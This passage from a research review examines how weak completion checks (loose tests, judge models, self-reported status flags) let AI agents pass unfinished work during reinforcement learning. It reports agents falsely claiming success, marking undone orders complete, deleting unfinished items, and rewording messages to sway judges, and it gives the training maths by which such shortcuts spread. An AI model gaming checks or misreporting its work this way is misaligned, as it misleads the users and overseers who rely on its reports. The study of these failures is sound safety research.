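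Such tests can still be useful. For each issue, Kimi-Dev writes up to 40 patches and 40 tests, runs the patches against the tests, and submits the patch with the best results. It solved 60.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with 40 of each, and 48.0% with one of each. It could have chosen better patches using the benchmark's own tests, which suggests that its tests missed some differences between right and wrong patches.

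The incentive is worse if an agent writes the tests and is then rewarded for passing them. A Google DeepMind paper on a training method called MONA gives the example of an agent that writes a trivial test and then satisfies it. Such an agent can raise *f* in the inequality before doing any of the work. Kimi-Dev's rule blocks the crudest version, a test that always passes, because it doesn't fail on the old code. But the rule requires a gold patch, which new feature requests usually don't have.

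When a second model writes the tests, the agent no longer controls them, but they can still miss requirements. In FrogNano's model-written tasks, for example, most of the stated requirements had no matching test. Scale-SWE, one of the collections that Liu and colleagues examined, may have the same problem. According to them, one agent writes the tests and another writes the issue from those tests. This ensures that the issue mentions what the tests check, but a patch that ignores part of the issue can still pass.

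Scale-SWE had the highest share of tasks with loose tests, at 35.5%, compared with 28.1% for R2E-Gym and 21.8% for SWE-rebench. But Liu and colleagues elsewhere describe the Scale-SWE tests as human-written, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using a model to write the tests.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Many test suites also reject correct code. Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem by examining every assertion, or individual condition, in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. When a model flagged an assertion as possibly too strict, an agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the detail the assertion checked. The researchers counted the assertion as too strict only if the tests rejected this patch. They still relied on a model to judge whether the patch was a reasonable reading of the issue.

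In 1,091 tasks, or 55%, the researchers found at least one test assertion that required something neither the issue nor the repository settled. Both families of models upheld the verdict in 963 of those tasks, or 48% of the total. Around half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Other common causes were an interface that the issue didn't specify, an exact piece of text, and an arbitrary design choice. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions and agreed that 33 had this problem.

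Liu and colleagues found fewer of these errors. They classed 17.6% of their tasks as too restrictive, and rewrote the issue in another 6.9% because it left out legitimate behaviour that the tests checked. The combined 24.5% is less than half of the 55% in SWE-Gym. However, the collections differ, and Liu and colleagues gave each task a single verdict, so a test suite with both errors is counted under only one.

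In one example, a command-line program's help text leaves out an option. A patch that adds the option to the printed text solves the problem for users but earns no reward, because the hidden test also requires the function that prints the text to return it. The issue doesn't mention this requirement.

Such errors also affect the choice between stopping and finishing, because they lower *a*, the chance that the check accepts finished work, and so reduce the gain from continuing. With *f* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, lowering *a* from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces that gain, *p*(*a* − *f*), from 0.375 to 0.15. If further work carries a penalty of 0.2, stopping becomes the better choice.

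Another moto task comes close to the extreme case. The issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the hidden tests also require the same change in a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts that Zhang and colleagues recorded during training, 30 made the requested change but received no reward, the same result as submitting nothing. The only attempt that received a reward had also changed the second function.

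In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the tasks the untrained model never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. *The Verification Horizon* likewise reports a much larger share of poor-quality tasks among those a model never solved. By contrast, false positives, or incorrect patches that pass the tests, were common at every level of difficulty, making up 19% to 36% of passing patches.

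Some developers drop every task that a model never solves because they assume those tasks are too hard. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, this filter would have removed 40% of the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. It does little about false positives, because they pass the tests and the filter keeps tasks with passing attempts.

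## Judge models and status flags that accept a claim of success

Many agent tasks, such as handling a refund request or saving some emails to a folder, have no script to check the result. Developers often use a judge model instead, or a status field in which the agent records whether it succeeded. The chance that the check accepts unfinished work, *f*, can then depend on how the agent describes its work as well as on the work itself.

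### What the judge sees

Advani gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, although the database has no record of it. A judge that reads only this closing message has nothing to compare the claim with. Given the full transcript, it could detect that the agent never called the refund tool, but it would have to find that omission in a long record in which the agent keeps reporting progress.

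Developers can give the judge only the agent's tool calls and their results, without its messages. That record still depends on which calls the agent makes. If the agent doesn't look up the reservation after trying to change it, the record won't include a later copy of the reservation.

Judges of agents that click and type in ordinary programs usually get screenshots, which have the same gap because they show only what the agent had on screen. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) give their judge a worked example in which an agent has to back up some emails. The agent selects the emails, opens the "Save As" window and browses through folders, but no screenshot shows it saving anything. A judge that saw only the selected emails and the open window could easily conclude that the backup was done.

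The final state of the system is better evidence, since the airline's database would show that no refund exists. But someone has to decide which records to read and what they should contain, which is the work developers hoped to avoid by using a judge. The agent also writes some records itself. If it writes "complete" in a status field, a check that reads the field still relies on the agent's own claim.

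### How often agents claim success after failing

Most of Advani's data comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the system with the expected one. Advani collected 9,876 attempts by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failures by what the agent wrote in its closing message. The rest is 1,879 failed attempts at AppWorld's everyday app tasks, in which the agent had recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database.

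| Setting | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | n/a |

These are shares of failures. Most of the customer-service attempts succeeded, so false successes made up only about 6% of all attempts there.

The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found that the model tended to produce arguments that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

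In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state, so it can check an agent's claim to have fixed a phone. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis for telecom's lower share of false successes, since there is only one such domain and it produced just 15 of them. The word lists behind the labels might also explain the lower share, because they include refunds, reservations and orders but no phrases about phones or data connections. But they can't explain the whole difference, because even if every unclear telecom case were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in airline or retail.

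The word lists are a weakness of the customer-service figures in general. A failure counted as a false success if its closing message contained a completion phrase, such as "successfully" or "all set", and no phrase from a second list, such as "I cannot" or "unable to process". The words "has been" counted as a completion phrase, so "your request has been noted" would qualify. A human reader checked 200 labels and agreed with 91.5%, but that sample left out the unclear cases, which were about a fifth of all failures.

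The AppWorld labels avoid this problem because they come from the status field. But the 75.8% covers only the two agent designs that sometimes record a failure, and it excludes 1,042 attempts by those designs that ended without any status. If all of those attempts failed, false successes made up 49% of failures. The models are also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

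The AppWorld records show what a premature stop can look like. The calls that best predicted a false success were ones that read data, such as fetching the same list of payments several times, followed by the call that ends the task. The agent had looked things up without changing anything. False success was most common on the easiest tasks, at 88.2% of failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents averaged 23 calls before falsely recording success and 37 before admitting failure. On the hardest, they averaged 51 before a false claim and 34 before an admission. Stopping too soon therefore explains the easy cases better than the hard ones.

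### How well judges notice

Advani then gave five judge models a sample that included about 95 false successes and 105 genuine ones. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating for that verdict. Advani converted these into a score for how likely the attempt was to have failed.

The measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

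| What the judge got | Best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.576 | 0.478 |
| Transcript without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| Only user requests, tool calls and results | 0.605 | 0.479 |
| Full transcript and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| Full transcript, to review turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
| Full transcript and the task's official specification | 0.632 | 0.528 |

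Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in every row, and no combination scored above 0.65. Several results were no better than chance. With about 100 attempts of each kind, gaps of a few hundredths between rows may be noise. None of the five judges is a current frontier model, so 0.65 isn't an upper limit for judge models in general.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. A comparison of false successes with honest failures supports this well. Both are failed attempts, so a judge that looked only at the outcome would score them alike, with an AUROC of about 0.5 for separating them. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, which means that in at least 70% of pairs, the judge rated the attempt that admitted failure as more likely to have failed.

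In a small experiment on wording, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 attempts (24%). If such a judge controls the reward, an agent that has failed can raise *f* by rewriting one message, which is far less work than completing the task.

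Confident language can't fully explain the problem, because the best judge still scored only 0.605 when the agent's messages were removed. Some of the difficulty may be that a transcript doesn't show what the correct final state would be.

Advani doubts this. The official specification includes the expected actions, yet Sonnet scored 0.632 with it, slightly below the 0.640 it scored when the closing message was left out. Advani concludes that judges have the information but don't use it. But judges given the specification also received the full transcript, including the closing message, so the fairer comparison is with the full transcript alone, where Sonnet scored 0.576. GPT-4o also improved with the specification, from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama stayed the same. The specification may have helped a little, but far less than one would expect from something close to an answer key.

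The judges' AUROC on AppWorld doesn't show how often they accept false successes, because the sample contained only false successes and honest failures, with no genuine successes for comparison. Agents in AppWorld write no closing message, so the judges got lists of program calls. The best AUROC was 0.537, from GPT-4o after a reminder that calls which only read data can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani takes this as a second failure of the judges and suggests that they mistake a long list of calls for a finished task. But every attempt in the sample had failed, so even a judge that was right about all of them would score about 0.5.

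Advani also trained simple statistical classifiers on labelled attempts. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks absent from the training data. Reviewing the 10% of attempts it ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the flagged attempts would be false alarms. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of each domain. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline attempts and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Such a classifier can help a company choose what to review, but it would be risky as a completion check because an agent could learn to avoid the phrases that trigger it.

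### Status flags

Checking a status flag takes less compute than running a judge model, because the check reads a single field. In AppWorld, the two agent designs that sometimes report failure recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those attempts (71%) had failed. If the flag had decided the reward, its false-positive rate for these designs would have been 75.8% among attempts with a status. For the other two designs, which record "success" whenever they complete a run, the rate would have been 100%.

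Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task that has both a score based on status flags and a stricter private check. The agent has to reconcile a list of orders with delivery records. For each order, it records the outcome and the quantity delivered, and cites the delivery record that proves both. A separate tool marks an order as complete, whether or not the agent has reconciled it. The agent can see a score, which is the share of listed orders marked complete. The private check ignores these marks and counts the attempt as a success only if the agent submitted its report, kept every required order on the list and made a correct entry for each one.

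In a scripted example with six orders, the agent reconciles three but marks all six complete. The three extra calls to the marking tool bring the visible score to 1.0. Reconciling the other three orders would satisfy the private check but would not raise the visible score, so an agent trained on that score has no reason to do it.

Another scripted agent also scores 1.0 by removing the three unfinished orders from the list. Its closing report is literally true, because every order still on the list is complete. A judge that read only the report would be unlikely to detect that half the orders had been removed.

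Completion flags can also overstate or understate progress when the agent isn't taking a shortcut. Kezendirane ran 60 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had not been trained on the score. In 35 of them the agent failed through ordinary mistakes, such as recording a wrong quantity, and in 29 of those 35 the visible score was higher than the share of orders it had got right. When an even smaller model attempted a simplified version of the task, the score was lower than its real progress in 160 of its 162 ordinary failures, because it had reconciled orders correctly but not marked them complete.

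### When the judge decides the reward

None of the studies above used the judge or the flag to train an agent, but ZeroGUI uses a judge to train agents that operate a computer through screenshots. A language model generates the training tasks, so there is no script to check the results. Instead, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a judge model that can read images, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

Yang and colleagues show this judge the task and every screenshot but withhold everything the agent wrote, because the agent's responses may describe successes that did not happen. They also query the judge four times and give the reward only if all four answers are "success".

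They tested these choices by labelling a set of attempts by hand and comparing several versions of the judge on it. They also trained a separate agent with each version and measured each agent's success on tasks in three desktop programs.

| What the judge got | Accepted attempts that were good | Genuine successes accepted | Bad attempts accepted | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
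| Last screenshot only | 47.5% | 40.4% | 21 | low (no figure given) |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 44 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 15 | 27.2% |

The counts of bad attempts are calculated from the two percentages beside them, which fit a set with 47 genuine successes. Adding the agent's responses led the judge to accept 6 more of the genuine successes and 19 more of the bad attempts, so most of the additional acceptances were wrong.

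The agents trained with these judges differed less than the judges did. Adding the responses lowered the agents' success rate by 1.6 percentage points, and voting raised it by 1.6. On the full benchmark, repeated tests of a single agent had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the ranking is plausible but uncertain. Even with the best version of the judge, 38.5% of the attempts it rewarded were bad.

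Voting helps only with mistakes that the judge makes some of the time. Suppose it accepts a certain piece of unfinished work with probability 0.5. If all four independent votes must accept, *f* falls to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If the judge accepts that work every time, *f* stays at 1 however often it votes. Voting also rejects more finished work, lowering an acceptance rate of 0.9 to 0.66. In ZeroGUI, 25 bad attempts passed a single vote and 15 still passed all four, which suggests that the judge repeats many of its mistakes.

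The trained agent may also have become less likely to report failure. The full OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks, 30 of which are impossible by design and should be answered "FAIL". After training, the agent's success rate rose from 17.7% to 20.2% on all tasks and from 11.3% to 15.8% on the possible ones, which implies that it fell from about 90% to about 70% on the impossible ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognise an impossible task, or that its false positives may have made the agent overconfident. They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to counter this. In the smaller test on three programs, an agent trained without them recognised 22.1% of the impossible tasks, compared with 41.3% for an agent trained with them.

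### Judges that find too much fault

Judge models don't always err on the side of accepting. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained an auditor model to pose as a customer, talk to a flight-booking agent and try to make it break any of its 20 policies. Fixed rules checked for breaches of 16 policies. A judge model checked the four that needed interpretation, such as the requirement to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

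Two of the researchers labelled 208 of the judge's cases and agreed with each other almost every time. The judge's labels matched theirs in only 39.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.084, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For three of the four policies, most of the breaches the judge reported weren't breaches. None of its reports of missing confirmations were right, and only 12% of its reports of failures to suggest a round trip were. For failures to mention premium options, 65% were right.

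A completion check with this tendency would reject finished work, which lowers *a* just as overly strict tests do. In PROBE's own training, the auditor earned its reward from reported breaches, so it learned to produce more of the false ones. When Mishra and colleagues later replaced the judge with fixed rules and rescored the auditors, the share of policies exposed by the best ones fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

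Instructing a lenient judge model to be more suspicious therefore does not reliably fix it. The judge may accept less unfinished work but reject more finished work, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

### Evidence the agent can't simply assert

A more promising approach is to give the judge better evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProRe, in which the judge breaks its question into smaller checks and an agent carries them out in the live system. For the airline refund, the agent would open the customer's account and look for the payment. According to the survey, this makes the rewards more precise and improves the agents trained on them.

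SmartSnap trains an agent to complete a task and to collect screenshots that show it has done so. A small judge model then examines those screenshots instead of the whole record of the run. To earn the reward, the agent has to look at its own result before it stops, which the coding agents in RUIBench often didn't do.

Letting the agent select the evidence weakens the check, because the agent can submit accurate screenshots of the requirements it met and none of the one it skipped. To catch this, the judge needs a list of every requirement and has to reject the attempt if any of them lacks proof.

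Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, leave much less to the judge. Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as adding one year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. For each task, people wrote down the actions that a correct solution has to take, counting only those that change something. The agent can read as much as it likes. The verifier then compares its changes with the list:

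1. The agent must have used the same tools the same number of times.
2. Exact values, such as the identifier of an email, must match. A judge model compares only free text, such as the wording of a message.
3. Actions that depend on others must come after them, and some must happen at the right time.
4. Every action on the list must have a match.

If ten contacts need a new age and the agent updates eight, two actions have no match, so the attempt fails whatever the agent tells the user.

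Froger and colleagues compared this verifier with a judge model that received all the agent's actions and the same criteria in a single prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B and assessed the same 450 hand-labelled attempts.

| | Judge alone | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the human label | 72% | 98% |
| Accepted attempts that were good | 53% | 99% |
| Good attempts accepted | 83% | 95% |

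From these figures, the false-positive rate works out to about 33% for the judge alone and less than 1% for the verifier. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from how Froger and colleagues divided up the question. In the verifier, the judge only had to decide whether two pieces of text meant the same thing, rather than whether the whole task was complete.

This accuracy depends on a hand-written solution for every task, which ZeroGUI's invented tasks don't have. The verifier also accepts only one set of changes as correct. If that set includes a message sent through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app instead, the attempt fails, even if the right person gets the right message.

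The 450 attempts came from agents that had not trained against the verifier. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to produce worthless answers that the remaining judge accepted, and they had to add a further check to stop this.

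## How training reinforces unfinished work that passes

A weak check accepts or rejects each attempt separately, but GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. Those other attempts therefore also affect what an agent learns from passing early.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Two finish the work and pass, three leave part of it undone and pass anyway, and three fail. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Without the division by the standard deviation, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.375 and each failing attempt −0.625.

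Finished and unfinished passes get the same advantage per attempt, but there are more unfinished ones, so they receive 1.125 in total, compared with 0.75 for the finished ones. If a better check rejected two of the three unfinished passes, the mean reward would fall to 0.375. Each pass would then get an advantage of +0.625, and each failure −0.375.

| Attempts | Rewards, weak check | Total advantage | Rewards, better check | Total advantage |
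|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 finished | 1, 1 | +0.75 | 1, 1 | +1.25 |
| 3 unfinished that pass the weak check | 1, 1, 1 | +1.125 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.125 |
| 3 that fail either way | 0, 0, 0 | −1.875 | 0, 0, 0 | −1.125 |

The finished attempts get more reinforcement under the better check, although their own rewards are the same. Together, the three unfinished attempts now slightly discourage stopping early, because only a third of them pass, which is below the group's average of 37.5%. But the one that still passes gets +0.625 instead of +0.375. If it differs recognisably from the two that the check now rejects, training reinforces that kind of unfinished work more strongly than before.

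### Why equal rewards don't keep the balance

One might expect two equally rewarded ways of passing to stay in proportion. A simple model shows why they may not. It treats finishing, passing with unfinished work and failing as three options. A softmax policy keeps a score for each option and makes the option's probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. The average update is

change in score = learning rate × probability of the option × advantage of the option

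The update multiplies each option's advantage by its probability because the model learns more often from options it samples more often. With the weak check, unfinished passes have a probability of 0.375 and finished passes 0.25, and both have an advantage of 0.375. At a learning rate of 1, the score for unfinished passes rises by 0.141 and the score for finished passes by 0.094. Unfinished passes start out 1.5 times as common as finished ones, and this ratio grows with every update.

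Repeating the update in very small steps gives this path:

| Attempts that pass | Finished | Unfinished but passing |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (start) | 25% | 37.5% |
| 87% | 30% | 57% |
| 95% | 28% | 67% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% |

At first, finished work becomes more common, because it and unfinished work that passes both replace failures. Once about 87% of attempts pass, finished work starts to decline while the average reward keeps rising. The decline to 20% takes roughly ten times as many updates as the initial rise, because advantages shrink as failures become rare. A short training run could end before the decline begins.

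The outcome depends heavily on the starting frequencies. If 37.5% of attempts had been finished and 25% unfinished but passing, the last two columns would swap, and finished work would reach 79%. *Rate or Fate?* proves more generally that under GRPO, the most common of several correct routes eventually takes all the probability. The proof relies only on these routes earning the same reward, so it should also apply to an unfinished route that the check always accepts.

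Whether the more common route takes over depends on how the update works. The same paper analyses a version that penalises each update for moving the probabilities far from their current values. Each option's probability is then multiplied by a factor that depends only on its advantage, so the ratio between the two passing routes stays at 1.5 and finished work climbs to about 40%. Real language models also don't keep three separate scores, and an update from one task can change behaviour on another. So the more common route isn't certain to take over, but equal rewards don't push the model back towards finishing the work.

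A length penalty breaks the tie in favour of the shorter route. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each finished attempt in the group of eight, the mean reward falls to 0.6. Each finished attempt is then 0.3 above the mean, and each unfinished pass is 0.4 above it.

The effect is easier to see once nothing fails. In a group of six finished and two unfinished attempts that all pass, the same penalty gives the finished ones −0.025 each and the unfinished ones +0.075. Training now discourages finishing, even though most attempts finish. If the method also divides by the standard deviation, these advantages become −0.58 and +1.73. They would be almost the same with a penalty of 0.001, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Even a tiny penalty can therefore have a large effect when all attempts pass. (These sums assume that the reward ignores what the agent claims,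 which a penalty for false claims would change.)

### What the model must sample and the check must accept

Training can reinforce an error only if the model samples it and the check accepts it. An agent that never writes the doccmd shortcut can't learn from the reward the shortcut would earn. Liu and colleagues found loose tests in 30% of tasks, which shows that the checks would accept errors but not that a model would produce them. The false positives that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in ordinary attempts meet both conditions.

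Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both conditions before training. Their model solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and a judge model compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer at all, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For 14 patterns like these, they measured how often each judge accepted the pattern on 471 problems and how often the starting model produced it in 4,000 samples. They call the product of the two rates exposure:

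exposure = share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Multiplying this by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses per step.

Their original model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they added them to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they varied which patterns got which share to separate the effect of how often a pattern was sampled from the effect of whether it was accepted.

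In 12 of the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the one the model produced most often in only 2. The researchers then ran six tests with just two patterns each, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either acceptance rate or how often the model produced each pattern, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

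In four other runs, they blocked one pattern and predicted which one the model would exploit instead. They were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the starting model's responses overall, so the pattern earned barely more than an average response and never spread. In the group of eight, the three unfinished attempts got a negative total under the better check for a similar reason. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that includes this comparison:

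expected advantage = *s* × (*f* − *m*) ÷ √(*m*(1 − *m*))

Here *s* is the share of responses with the pattern, *f* is the judge's acceptance rate for it, and *m* is the average acceptance rate. An error that the judge sometimes accepts can therefore still become less common if *f* is below *m*. In the 24 runs used for the main comparison, this score separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure alone.

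Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Long agent tasks may pose a similar risk when few attempts pass.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. An agent might likewise begin with a common kind of unfinished work and later move to a rarer kind that passes more reliably. Unfinished work doesn't have to be planted, as Lyu and colleagues' strings were, because agents already produce plenty of it.

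### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the turning point in the softmax example more generally. Let *P* be the share of attempts that the check accepts and *Q* the share of accepted attempts that are wrong or unfinished. The share of correct work is then *P*(1 − *Q*), assuming that the check accepts all correct work. They prove that training goes through a period of rising reward and falling correctness if and only if, at some point,

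*P* × (rate of change of *Q*) > (1 − *Q*) × (rate of change of *P*)

The left side is the correct work lost as accepted attempts shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correct work gained as more attempts pass. In the softmax example, the right side is larger until about 87% of attempts pass, and the left side is larger after that.

Moya and colleagues also show when *Q* grows. Let **g**, **h** and **n** be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. *Q* grows if

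(**h** − **g**) · (**g** − **n**) + *Q*‖**h** − **g**‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with *Q*, so wrongly accepted work can speed up its own growth. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct work over rejected work also favour wrongly accepted work over correct work. For example, if many attempts fail because the agent runs out of turns, training will favour submitting sooner, which also makes an unfinished pass more likely than a finished one. If the first term is negative and outweighs the second, *Q* shrinks.

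In one experiment, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier part was wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct, 30% copied and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

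This resembles the task whose tests cover six of ten requirements, although the hint made the shortcut unusually easy and the fine-tuning made it common from the start. In the simpler simulations, the outcome also depended on how common wrong but accepted responses were at the start. When 10% of accepted responses were initially wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

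You can't detect the problem from the reward curve. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, responses and rewards recorded in training would look the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. They assume that the check stays fixed and never rejects correct work, and that updates are small and exact.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Other research on faulty checks is more reassuring, largely because it assumes random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the check's error rates don't depend on what a response contains. In the notation used here, the expected reward is then

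(*a* − *f*) × true reward + *f*

For the check in the earlier example of 100 attempts, this is about 0.73 × true reward + 0.22. The group comparison cancels the 0.22, and the 0.73 only weakens the signal.

By this reasoning, random errors affect how fast a model learns but not what it learns in the end. *Rate or Fate?* estimates that training takes about twice as long when Youden's index (*a* − *f*) is 0.5 instead of 1. Its experiments on Python tasks with added random errors confirmed that learning reverses when the index falls below zero.

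*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance of verifier errors. When the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, the trained model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892. Raising only the false-positive rate to 50% lowered the score to 0.878, while raising both rates to 50% lowered it to 0.781. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

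A weak check usually gives the same unfinished code the same verdict every time, and this changes the outcome of training. In the group of eight, the check accepts both finished attempts and half of the other six, so its index is 0.5. If it accepted each of those six at random half the time, finished work would eventually take over. But it always accepts one kind of unfinished work and always rejects the other, and finished work drops to 20% in the softmax calculation. The index never becomes negative, but it falls almost to zero as the false-positive rate rises from 50% to about 99%. A positive index at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee that finished work will take over.

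Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested repeated errors directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to a perfect check. With the perfect check, both models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. The results depended on the kind of error:

- **Random errors** delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.
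- **Repeated false negatives** also caused only a delay, even when the check rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other inserted repeated words that fooled the language detector.
- **Accepting answers that were close enough** stopped progress early. The false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every response earned the same reward and the model had little left to learn from.
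- **Accepting any response that contained a certain word** had different effects depending on the word. With "Certainly", the model stopped improving too soon. With "python", it learned to write code-like text with an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by the responses they usually appear in. For each trigger, they averaged the advantage a perfect check would have given the responses containing it. Common triggers tended to stop progress when this average was positive and caused collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear.

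The check's overall error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models would do. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial false-positive rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse.

Accepting near misses is probably the closest match to tests that accept partly finished work. It suggests that an agent trained with such tests will improve until its work reliably passes, then stay at that level. Whether it later gets worse may depend on whether attempts that stop early are usually good or bad, and on whether a length penalty favours shorter attempts.

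Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar effect without adding artificial errors. They trained two copies of a model, each with a different check, to find a logical rule that explains a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The first check only tested whether the answer gave each example the right label, so a plain list of the labels also passed. The second renamed the objects first, which made such lists fail. With the first check, a gap between how often the model passed and how often it found a real rule opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the second the gap stayed near zero.

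A check that accepts too much can reward unnecessary work as well as unfinished work. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. One of their checks tested whether the cited reasons were sufficient but ignored irrelevant ones, and the model learned to cite too many. Its score on this check ended at 0.94, while its score on an exact check fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another check graded only the decision, which the model almost always got right, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from. By the same reasoning, an agent may learn to stop early if its check ignores missing work.

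Ordinary flaws in tests can do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, with training on a newer suite of about 105 tests per problem. It used five pairs of 400-step runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On new problems, the models trained with the larger suite scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +0.7. About 48% of the false positives rewarded in the runs with the smaller suite were genuinely wrong code. Their share was already at its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow, even in a follow-up twice as long.

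These errors were repeated, so randomness can't explain why they did so little harm. More likely, the bugs were specific to each problem, so learning one would not help the model pass another. The programs were also short, so the model could save little work by stopping early.

### From single answers to stopping

None of these experiments tested an agent's decision to stop. The arithmetic, mathematics, digit and logic tasks each have a single answer. Arunkumar and colleagues asked for one explanation, and the Python tasks in *Rate or Fate?* and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* required one program. The theory also treats a whole response as one choice. An agent makes many choices before it stops, and each depends on what it has found so far.

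The results carry over only if an agent stops at different points when it attempts the same task. If all eight attempts stop at the same unfinished point and pass, the rewards neither strengthen nor correct the habit of stopping early. The check also has to accept early stops at a higher rate than it accepts attempts overall.

The reward also has to affect the stop itself, but GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the attempts that stopped early in one group also happened to edit a different file, the update reinforces that edit too. Over many tasks, such coincidences should roughly cancel out, but only if early stopping keeps earning more than the average reward.

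Finally, the habit has to transfer from one task to another. A model can reuse little from a bug in one MBPP function, but it can apply the habit of submitting once its own tests pass to any coding task. Ma and colleagues' AppWorld agents offer some evidence of transfer, since they seem to have carried a habit of using fewer turns from easy tasks to hard ones. But that habit came from discounting, so the result doesn't show that a weak check alone would create one.

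## When trained agents stop and what they then claim

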